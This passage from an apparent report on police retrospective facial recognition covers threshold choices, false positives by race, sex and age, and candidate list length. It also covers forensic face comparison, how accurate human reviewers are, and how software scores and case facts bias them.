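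Applying the formula to the Police National Database requires a much bigger extrapolation. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that police can search about 19 million custody photographs, roughly 105 times as many as the laboratory used. At a threshold of 0.80, the formula raises the false positive rate from the measured 2.7 per cent to about 94 per cent. At 0.85, the rate rises from 0.2 per cent to about 19 per cent. Even at 0.90, where the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be nearly 0.1 per cent, which would become about 8 per cent in the larger gallery.

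These estimates are rough and probably too high for some groups, because the comparisons are not independent and the national database has a different mix of people. But they show why an agency cannot copy a threshold from a small test. A larger gallery produces more lookalikes, who can mislead a reviewer and later a witness, though it is also more likely to contain the offender.

### False positives by race, sex and age

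Press reports said the Cognitec software returned false positives in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The laboratory's full report confirms these figures, but they apply only at a threshold of 0.80 and to searches for people who were not in the gallery. The Home Office's summary omits the figures and says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to include some groups incorrectly.

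Dividing the groups by sex shows that Black women account for most of the Black rate.

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

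The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

The difference between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. About 1,600 of the searches were for white volunteers, so their rate of 0.04 per cent probably comes from a single false positive. Given the laboratory's margin of error, the rate for Black volunteers could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 8.4 per cent. The ratio of the two rates, about 140 to 1, is therefore too uncertain to treat as a fixed property of the software.

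A high threshold of 0.90 removed this gap, with no false positives for any group, but created another. Of the people who were in the gallery, the software found 97.9 per cent of Asian people, 91.3 per cent of white people and 86.9 per cent of Black people. A missed match can harm a victim whose attacker police fail to identify, or the family of a missing person, but it seldom harms the person in the probe image.

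False positives usually harm people in the gallery who are of the same race and sex as the person police are looking for. When the laboratory ran an equal number of searches in each group for people who were not in the gallery and set no threshold, Black women made up 20 per cent of the top candidates. With a threshold of 0.70, they made up 37 per cent, but only about a third of the searches returned anyone. The threshold made the list less balanced but reduced the number of people wrongly listed in every group, so an agency should look at these numbers as well as each group's share.

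The laboratory's equal-sized groups also differ from the mix of people police arrest. White men account for about 69 per cent of arrests in the official figures the laboratory cites, and Black women for about 1 per cent. If the national database has the same mix, it contains over 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test gallery did, but only about six times as many of Black women. That would add far more lookalikes for white men and could narrow the gap between the groups.

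### How many leads are true in 1,000 searches

Even a fairly low false positive rate can produce many false leads when the offender is usually not in the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the gallery contains the offender in 200 of them. The images are mediocre, so the software finds the offender in half of those 200, which gives 100 true leads. Any lead from the other 800 searches is false.

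If all the searches were for Black people, the false positive rate of 5.5 per cent measured at a threshold of 0.80 would give 44 false leads from those 800 searches, and about 69 per cent of the leads would be true. If all the searches were for white people, a rate of 0.04 per cent would give 0.3 false leads, so nearly every lead would be true. An investigator who found the software reliable in one group of cases could therefore be badly wrong to trust it as much in another.

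This calculation counts one lead per search and ignores wrong candidates in the 100 searches where the software missed an offender who was there. At a false positive rate of 5.5 per cent, those searches would add five or six more false leads. The calculation also combines an assumed success rate for mediocre images with a false positive rate measured on good ones.

A worse image lowers the number of true leads, but its effect on false ones is harder to predict. The next table starts with the 5.5 per cent case, then shows what happens if the software finds only a tenth of the offenders in the gallery. In the final row, police lower the threshold to find some of the missed offenders, and the false positive rate rises to the 23.7 per cent that the laboratory measured for Black people at a threshold of 0.75.

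| Image and setting | True leads | False positive rate | False leads | Share of leads that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediocre image | 100 | 5.5% | 44 | 69% |
| Worse image, strangers' scores unchanged | 20 | 5.5% | 44 | 31% |
| Worse image, strangers' scores also fall | 20 | 1% | 8 | 71% |
| Worse image, more strangers look alike | 20 | 11% | 88 | 19% |
| Worse image, police lower the threshold | 30 | 23.7% | 190 | 14% |

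If blur lowers everyone's scores, police get far fewer leads, though the remaining ones may be as reliable as before. Police may then be tempted to lower the threshold. In this example, that adds ten true leads and between 102 and 182 false ones, depending on which worse-image row is the starting point.

Twenty true leads in 1,000 searches is a plausible figure. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2 per cent* attributes a similar match rate in Scotland to poor images. Neither the laboratory's 99 per cent success rate nor the one in ten assumed here would apply to every police force, so each force should record how often its own leads prove right.

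### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published them. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the differences between groups. It reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

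NPCC documents obtained by the journalists show that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match a month. One document described the effect on operations as "significant" and reported complaints that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit".

It is not clear from the figures how many of the lost results included the right person. If the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, it found 92 per cent of the people who were in the gallery and returned no strangers. A result rate of 14 per cent would then mean that the offender was in the gallery in about 15 per cent of searches. At the old threshold, at most about 15 of the 56 results per hundred searches could therefore have included the right person, and at least 41 or so would have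 contained only strangers.

Police could reasonably reply that their images are much worse than the laboratory's, so the higher threshold may have removed many true matches with low scores. Forces could settle the question by sampling the lost results and checking how many led to a suspect whom other evidence confirmed. Without such a check, the drop from 56 to 14 per cent is weak evidence that the lower threshold solves more crimes.

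The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches at the operational setting. The laboratory's rate was only 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower, where differences between groups were large.

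According to DESIblitz, the NPCC's lead for the database said the return to the old threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The NPCC also reissued training and guidance, and said it was confident that existing safeguards protect people from the bias. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

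The NPCC's position depends on reviewers rejecting the extra strangers. The laboratory deliberately left human review out of its test, so its results are not evidence that they do. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectorate later could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The article dates both the announcement of the threshold increase and its reversal to November 2024.

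Outside regulators had little chance to object. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The MP Dawn Butler pointed out in late 2024 that police can also lower the threshold for live cameras without a judge's approval. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for live use, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, but POST found some systems running at 0.6.

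### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face matching service. It budgeted £3.9 million for the service in one year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, and the inspectorate has since recommended that it set up the national system by December 2027.

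The laboratory tested Idemia's software on the same volunteers with a gallery of about the same size, and the results were much better. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. With any threshold between these scores, the software found every volunteer who was in the gallery and returned no strangers, so there was no difference between groups.

Some differences returned outside this range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the laboratory did not find the differences by race statistically significant. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8 per cent of Black women and 4.7 per cent of Black men.

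The gap between the scores of strangers and true matches may disappear in police use. In the laboratory's results, the threshold had to rise by about 130 to 150 points to halve the false positive rate. If that pattern continued, a gallery 105 times as large would raise the highest stranger scores by about 900 to 1,000 points, roughly enough to close the 930-point gap. Poor probe images would also lower the scores of true matches. The software would probably still be much better than Cognitec's, but police should not expect any threshold to eliminate errors.

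The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence. The Home Office will monitor the service in use, and police can consider changing the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. Forces that get too few leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again. Publishing the setting and requiring a test on real police images before anyone changes it would help.

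### How many candidates to show a reviewer

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also leaves the reviewer more strangers to reject. The laboratory assumed that a police search might return up to 200 candidates, but noted that real lists may be somewhat shorter. With its good images, the right person was in the top two places in every search that Cognitec's software could process, so the other 198 places added only strangers. With a poor image, the right person may be much further down the list.

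Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how the length of the candidate list affects reviewers. They ran one experiment with inexperienced reviewers and another with experienced ones. In both, lists of 100 candidates led reviewers to choose the wrong person more often and find the right person less often. Reviewers also took longer and felt less confident.

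The response times suggest a reason. Correct answers tended to come quickly. Reviewers who could not find a match often guessed, which produced many errors. A reviewer who has checked the list and found no one should therefore be able to report "no match" without pressure to name the closest face.

A longer list can reduce the number of offenders police identify. In a hypothetical set of 100 searches, a list of ten candidates includes the right person 60 times, and the reviewer recognises him in 80 per cent of those cases, which gives 48 identifications. A list of 100 candidates includes him 70 times, but the reviewer recognises him in only 60 per cent of those cases, which gives 42.

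An agency could start with at most ten candidates, all above a threshold it has tested on similar images, and allow an empty list. In a murder case, looking further down the ranking may be worthwhile. The reviewer should then record the longer search and the reason for it, because a match found at rank 80, after the first ten candidates were rejected, deserves more suspicion than one found among the first ten.

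## Comparing the faces: what reviewers do and how often they are right

A reviewer who opens a candidate list sees the probe image and perhaps ten photographs of similar-looking people. OSAC recommends comparing the faces one feature at a time, a method called morphological analysis, for every kind of facial comparison from a border check to evidence in court. It does not accept the approach most people would take, which is to look at each face as a whole and ask whether it seems like the same person.

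### How to compare two faces feature by feature

Examiners usually work in four steps. They first study each image alone and note which features it shows clearly enough to use. They then place the images side by side and list the similarities and differences. Next, they weigh these to reach an opinion. Finally, another examiner checks the opinion or repeats the analysis. Studying each image alone matters because an examiner who has already seen a mole in a sharp custody photograph may mistake noise in a CCTV still for the same mole.

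A standard list of features, such as iTeh Standards' *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis*, helps examiners avoid skipping anything. That list runs from the top of the face to the bottom, rather than in order of importance, and includes the neck. Examiners should describe the shape of each feature rather than sort it into a type such as "Roman nose", because different examiners often sort the same face differently.

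The examiner then has to decide what each difference means. OSAC's *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults* (2021) rates the stability of each feature in the same person from high (little or no change) to low (potentially substantial change).

| Feature | Change of expression | More than five years | Marked weight change | Deliberate alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | High | High | High | High |
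| Bridge of the nose | High | High | High | Low |
| Rim of the ear | High | High | High | Low |
| Ear lobe | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Jawline | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Tip of the nose | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Lips | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Hairline | High | Low | High | Low |
| Scars | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Suppose the reviewer in the shop theft example is comparing the thief with candidate A, whose custody photograph is six years old. The thief has a thinner face and a higher hairline, but weight loss and ageing could explain both, so these differences are weak evidence against a match. If both pictures clearly show the left ear and the shape of its rim differs, the six-year gap cannot easily explain the difference. The reviewer should check whether the camera angle or an injury could explain it, and reject A if neither does.

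A difference in a facial feature rules out a candidate if both images show the feature clearly and nothing could plausibly have changed it on the same person. One such difference outweighs many similarities, because the software selects candidates who resemble the person in the searched image.

The order of the pictures matters when reviewers compare marks and scars. A scar that appears only in the recent footage may be new, but an old scar that appears only in the earlier custody photograph is harder to explain, although make-up or a beard could hide it. Scars can also change a good deal for up to a year after the wound heals. Moles often last for years, but spots do not, and in a blurred image a reviewer may be unable to tell a mole from a spot or a mark left by image compression.

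A stable feature can still be common. Someone's nose may keep the same straight bridge for fifty years, and millions of other people may have one like it. OSAC's ratings cover how features change, not how common they are, and they are based mainly on practitioners' shared opinion because the scientific literature is thin. An examiner therefore has no table of frequencies for calculating how likely a stranger is to match on the same features.

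OSAC rules out measuring the face for casework. The distance between the inner corners of the eyes is stable on the head, but in a photograph it changes with the lens, the angle and the distance from the camera. Studies of such measurements have produced inconsistent results. OSAC allows examiners to overlay one face on the other only as an aid to feature comparison, and only when both pictures show the face from the same viewpoint.

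### When the answer is "inconclusive"

When the images don't show enough to support either answer, the examiner should report "inconclusive", which leaves the candidate neither identified nor cleared. A reviewer who has to answer yes or no will get some of these cases wrong.

Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Facial Image Comparison*, compared how three border and immigration agencies in different countries express their opinions. All three use a scale from −3 (strongest support for different people) to +3 (strongest support for the same person), with 0 for inconclusive, but two call +2 "moderate" support and the third calls it "strong". No standard scale exists, so an investigator who receives a report of "strong support" needs to see the whole scale to know what it means.

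Six examiners from these agencies worked on the same test case, which contained one true match and one false one. All six gave the true match +2 and the false one −2. This suggests that they apply the method consistently. The result is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes, because there were only two comparisons and the organisers had aimed for moderate difficulty.

A full comparison under the Danish procedure takes half a day, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*, so ten candidates would take a working week. A reviewer therefore has to reject most of the list quickly and compare only one or two faces closely. The quick rejections depend on an impression of the whole face, which OSAC does not count as a method.

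### Why unfamiliar faces are hard

People can recognise a relative in a terrible photograph because they have seen that face at many angles, in many lights and at several ages, and know how it varies. A reviewer who has two pictures of a stranger cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from the person or from the camera. The reviewer can therefore mistake one stranger for two people, or two strangers photographed in the same way for one person.

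This causes errors even with excellent pictures. In an early experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a young man among ten sharp, front-facing photographs with similar lighting. The matching pictures were taken only minutes apart, yet participants made errors 30 per cent of the time. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate for pairs of unfamiliar faces at 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the test. Individual performance ranges from almost perfect to barely better than guessing.

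### Passport officers and real candidate lists

A candidate list is harder than those tests, because software has searched a large database for the closest lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used Cognitec software, an older product from the company that supplies the Police National Database, to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and return the eight most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. The adults' earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

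In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45 per cent of adults, 41 per cent of adolescents and 39 per cent of children. The second compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list. The 48 untrained people were right 47.6 per cent of the time. The 24 passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day at work, were right 48.1 per cent of the time, and seven specialist facial examiners from the same office were right 69.1 per cent of the time.

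Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the officers. The officers' work still had some value, because they found some of the right people, while someone who always answered "not there" would never catch a fraud. But the officers also named so many wrong people that these errors cancelled out that benefit in their overall score.

The specialists did better than the other groups mainly by naming the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they picked someone else about 20 percentage points less often and found the applicant about 18 points more often. They were as likely as everyone else to say wrongly that the applicant was absent. Their skill is useful in police work because naming the wrong person can lead to an arrest.

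White and colleagues use too simple a calculation to conclude that human error could halve the accuracy of the whole system. Benchmark tests measure how often the software puts the right person on the list. The comparable human figure is how often reviewers find the right person when that person is on the list, but the 48 per cent also includes lists without the right person.

The experiment may also have been easier than real passport work because half the lists in the test contained a match, whereas by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Earlier laboratory work suggests that people become worse at spotting something when it is rare. A police reviewer whose searches mostly return strangers may miss matches for the same reason, or may come to expect a match because colleagues believe the suspect is in the database.

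### Examiners and super-recognisers

The specialists in the Australian test had about two seconds for each face, far less than they would spend on a real case. A 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues let professionals work as they normally do. NIST presented it as the first to measure the accuracy of forensic facial examiners under casework conditions. Students had an error rate of over 30 per cent, while the professional groups averaged under 10 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score.

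Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, do about as well without training, and some police forces recruit them to review images. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave them a European proficiency test meant for forensic examiners. It had 20 difficult pairs of faces, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. The untrained group included 65 London police officers, and the algorithms were open-source programs.

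| Group | Number tested | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Facial examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Police officers and students with no experience | 106 | 76.2% |

Participants rated each pair on an 11-point scale from "different people" to "same person". These scores give the chance that someone rated a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so they are not percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

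The small difference between examiners and super-recognisers could be due to chance, but the two groups worked at very different speeds. Examiners reported spending about 26 minutes on each pair (8.7 hours in total), and super-recognisers about three minutes (1.1 hours). In another test, super-recognisers were very accurate after seeing a pair for two seconds. Examiners did no better than students at two seconds and outperformed them only at 30 seconds. An agency that makes examiners work at the pace of a busy control room may therefore gain little from hiring them.

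The groups also made different mistakes. Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. They answered "inconclusive" for 9.1 per cent of pairs, against 0.3 per cent for super-recognisers, and tended to do so on the pairs that super-recognisers got wrong. However, the 16 examiners each judged only seven pairs of different people, making 112 decisions in total, so a confident error rate of nearly 3 per cent could still have produced no such errors.

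Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers should screen candidate lists and pass likely matches to examiners. They argue that further investigation can often quickly eliminate a wrong candidate at this stage. This is reasonable only if investigators always do that work, and police arrested Christopher Gatlin without it. Police super-recognisers were also more inclined to answer "same person" than super-recognisers from the general public. A force that uses super-recognisers should at least require an examiner's opinion before sending a name to a detective.

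Laboratories, which used two to seven people each, did best, probably because they combined several opinions. When Towler and colleagues averaged the separate ratings of two or three experts, they roughly matched the laboratories' accuracy. Averaging human ratings with an algorithm's did better still, with scores between 92 and 99 per cent. Police can't get this benefit from the software that ran the search, because its high score put the stranger on the list, and counting that score again would repeat the mistake. Towler and colleagues therefore propose checking the result with a second algorithm.

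Examiners keep some of their advantage when a mask covers part of the face. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs in which one face wore a mask. Both groups did better than people without their training. Norell's experiment showed that even experts can get only about half of their answers right when the faces are low-resolution.

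### What training and experience change

Years in the job alone seem to make little difference to accuracy. White and colleagues found no link between accuracy and length of service among either the passport officers, some of whom had served for over 20 years, or the specialists. Officers who check lists all day rarely learn which of their answers were wrong, because they normally hear nothing more about a fraudulent application once they have accepted it. Practice therefore gives them little chance to improve.

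Some recommended training methods have failed to improve accuracy in tests. Others have worked, including telling beginners which facial features to concentrate on, giving people feedback on each answer, and letting them make decisions in groups. An agency should therefore ask a training provider for before-and-after test results, since a certificate of attendance is not evidence of accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of the examiners' skill comes from training. The Australian passport office chose its specialists without a formal test, but people who were good with faces may have wanted the job and stayed in it. However, the examiners' need for time and their caution about naming someone look like learned habits, and the police super-recognisers did not learn that caution just by working for the police.

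Choosing reviewers by test is easier to defend. Scores in the Australian study ranged from 20 to 85 per cent among people doing similar work in the same office, and earlier research found that such differences persist from one test to another. A force could test applicants on lists with known answers, including many without the right person, and appoint those who rarely pick the wrong person. White and colleagues also suggest inserting known matches into real work to measure accuracy over time. IAI advises that skilled practitioners should spend at least half their working time on facial identification, but the results on length of service suggest that time spent on the work alone is a poor substitute for testing.

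### Better software makes the remaining faces harder

The people in White's experiment did worse than those in Bruce's even when the right person was absent, so ageing could not explain all the difference. White and colleagues attribute the rest to the software, which could pick lookalikes from over a million photographs. Participants were also slightly more accurate for non-white applicants (52 per cent) than for white ones (48 per cent), although people usually do worse with faces of another ethnic group. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants.

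Improving the algorithm can have a similar effect. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024), in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, found that newer algorithms produce candidates that are harder for people to review. A weak algorithm may rank a stranger highly because the lighting or pose is similar, and a reviewer can quickly dismiss him. A stronger algorithm is less affected by lighting, so the strangers it ranks highly are more likely to have similar faces.

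Barragan and colleagues had predicted something like this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They expected false matches from strictly set commercial software to be rare but hard to spot, because the two people would share features that humans notice. They expected missed matches to be easier to correct, since a reviewer can see the mask or injury that lowered the score. An officer at a passport gate can make this correction when the gate refuses a traveller, but a reviewer in a police search never sees anyone who scored below the threshold.

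Towler and colleagues, however, found that people tended to give lower similarity ratings to the different-person pairs that algorithms rated most similar. If this were generally true, reviewers would easily catch the software's worst mistakes, but the correlation was weak (−0.19) and the test included only seven different-person pairs.

### A direct test of whether people catch false matches

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with false matches from four current commercial algorithms. They used sharp, evenly lit pictures of about 2,100 people facing the camera with neutral expressions. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons of different people would give a false match.

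These thresholds divide the false matches into three score bands. A pair in the lowest band passes the one-in-1,000 threshold but not the next one. A pair in the highest band passes at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million. The researchers excluded twins and took the three highest-scoring usable pairs from each band. They also added the three lowest-scoring true pairs that were above all three bands and had photographs from different days.

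The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, choosing one of seven answers that ranged from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They did not see the software's score or verdict, so the results measure their own judgement. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

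The volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the most lenient band and 21 per cent of those in the strictest. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true pairs, even though the software had scored every true pair above every false match.

The rate for the middle band follows from two statistics in the paper. One, *d′*, measures how well reviewers separate true pairs from false ones. The other, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to answer "same person". With Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of false matches accepted is:

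share accepted = Φ(−*c* − *d′*/2)

For the middle band, *d′* is 1.70 and *c* is 0.41, which gives Φ(−1.26), or about 10.4 per cent. Performance therefore drops most between the middle band and the strictest one.

Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' detection of false matches fell from about 91 to 79 per cent at the strictest setting. Their data do not support the statement in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half". The share of false matches that reviewers accepted did more than double, which is a serious deterioration.

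Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, although all four were similarly accurate. In the strictest band, the same formula gives acceptance rates of about 17 per cent for two of the algorithms, 24 per cent for another and 29 per cent for the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when they buy software. This is sensible, but each figure comes from only three pairs of faces, so one unusually convincing pair could account for much of the difference, however many people looked at it.

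### Whether a stricter threshold still helps

Even if people are worse at catching the false matches that pass a strict threshold, an agency shouldn't lower the threshold for that reason. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera with a watchlist of 1,000, so that the system makes ten million comparisons of different people.

| Score band | False matches | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
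| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laxest, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| Middle, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10.4% | 94 |
| Strictest, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 19 |
| Above the strictest band | 10 | Not tested | Up to 10 |

A system set at one in 1,000 reports everything in the table, and about 880 false matches get past the reviewers. That number falls to about 113 to 123 at one in 10,000, and to only 19 to 29 at one in 100,000. The strictest setting cuts the software's false matches from 10,000 to 100, which far outweighs the reviewers' poorer performance on those that remain. It also gives them 9,900 fewer pairs to check.

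On these clean images, each algorithm missed no more than 1 per cent of the true matches at any of the thresholds, even the strictest. With CCTV stills, a strict threshold would miss a much larger share. Reviewers would add to the misses, since they failed to recognise a third of the true pairs.

A reviewer's agreement is also weaker evidence when the threshold is strict. Suppose a reported match has a 50 per cent chance of being right before review, and untrained reviewers recognise 67 per cent of true pairs in every band. If a reviewer accepts a match from the laxest band, the chance that it is right rises to about 89 per cent. For a match from the strictest band, it rises to only about 76 per cent, so a detective who treated the reviewer's agreement as conclusive would be wrong in nearly a quarter of such cases.

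The totals in the table are probably too high for sharp images. The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, and reviewers would presumably reject more of the ordinary ones. Each volunteer also saw nine false pairs and only three true ones, which may have made them more likely to answer "different". If most of the pairs had been true, they might have accepted more strangers and recognised more true pairs. The four sets of pictures shared several true pairs, so the 67 per cent figure is based on only six, which were also chosen to be hard. Edakoth and colleagues did not test poor-quality images.

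The untested matches above the strictest band matter most for police searches. The National Physical Laboratory measured a 2.7 per cent false positive rate for Cognitec's software with a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. That is roughly one false match in every 6.6 million comparisons, which is stricter than one in a million, though the two sets of images differ, so the rates are not exactly comparable. Police need a very strict threshold to keep the list short, because a search of 19 million photographs at a false match rate of one in a million would return about 19 strangers every time.

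Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse with false matches of this kind, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes than could be found among their 2,100 volunteers. Trained examiners would probably catch more of these false matches, but most police searches go to reviewers instead. A force could test its own staff by collecting false matches its software has made at the setting the force uses, mixing them with true matches, and asking staff to judge them without seeing the scores.

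## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

A reviewer can correct the software only by disagreeing with it. That is harder when the screen shows a candidate's rank, score or criminal record beside the face, because any of these can persuade reviewers to accept a match they would not have accepted from the faces alone. Their agreement then gives the investigator very little evidence beyond the software's own result.

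Reviewers show automation bias when they go along with the software, and contextual bias when they are influenced by facts that have no bearing on the comparison, such as an earlier conviction. A colleague's answer can also sway them, and pressure to work quickly leaves them less time to look at the faces.

### Scores and criminal records assigned at random

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) ran the closest imitation of a police search, reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as facial examiners. In each of two searches, participants compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with pictures of three candidates. The candidates were all lookalikes the researchers had found online, so the right answer was always "none of them".

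In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7. Candidates averaged 4.2 with the highest score, 3.6 with the middle one and 3.2 with the lowest. But the scores made no difference to the final choice. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5 per cent picked the candidate with the highest score and 33.6 per cent picked the one with the lowest.

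In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned a different description to each of the three candidates. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one was a Coast Guard veteran. The descriptions had a small effect on the similarity ratings and a large effect on the choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 per cent picked the man with the convictions, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Another 22 people picked the man who had been in prison at the time, perhaps because they noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

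These results don't show that case facts always influence people more than scores do. The faces were white in the first search and Black in the second, and most participants were white, so the second search may have been harder for them. Only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check, which probably weakened both effects. The candidates also looked less like the suspect than candidates in real searches usually do, and Stewart and Kukucka expect closer lookalikes to produce more bias.

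None of these participants was a professional. The evidence about professionals comes mainly from fingerprint work, where software also returns a ranked list. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled such lists before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. In an earlier experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their previous judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Expertise in comparing prints did not protect examiners from these influences, and there is little reason to expect expertise with faces to do so.

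### Similarity percentages in the Italian police system

Italian police search more than 10 million pictures with SARI, a system that always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested whether people can ignore them.

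The study's 180 untrained volunteers each searched ten lists of 50 faces. Five of the lists included the target. The volunteers studied the target's face for five seconds before each search and could click on any candidate to see the two faces together. One third saw no percentages, one third saw percentages, and one third saw percentages but were told to ignore them. The faces appeared in a grid, four at a time or one at a time.

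The percentages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the layout did. When the target was absent, volunteers wrongly picked someone from 28 per cent of the lists shown in the grid, 41 per cent of those shown four faces at a time and 40 per cent of those shown one face at a time.

That is weak evidence that percentages are harmless, because each combination of layout and instructions had only 20 people. The table shows how often each group picked someone when the target was absent.

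| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, with an instruction to ignore them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

When people saw one face at a time, showing the percentages nearly doubled wrong choices, and people told to ignore the percentages made even more. In the grid, the percentages did not increase wrong choices. This difference between layouts narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), so it may be due to chance.

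Naser and colleagues favour a grid layout, whereas Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time so that reviewers don't settle for the closest face. In the table, volunteers who saw one face at a time without percentages made fewer wrong choices than every other group except those who saw the grid and ignored the percentages. An agency that hides the percentages therefore has no clear reason to prefer the grid. The experiment also partly tested memory, because the target's face disappeared unless the volunteer clicked, while a police reviewer can keep the probe image in view.

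### "Same person" and "different people" labels

Some systems show a verdict rather than a number. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

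Volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the false pairs labelled "same person", 17 per cent of those labelled "different people" and 19 per cent of those with no label. They also accepted slightly more of the true pairs when the label was "same person". The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before accepting a match, but didn't make them measurably worse at telling true pairs from false ones.

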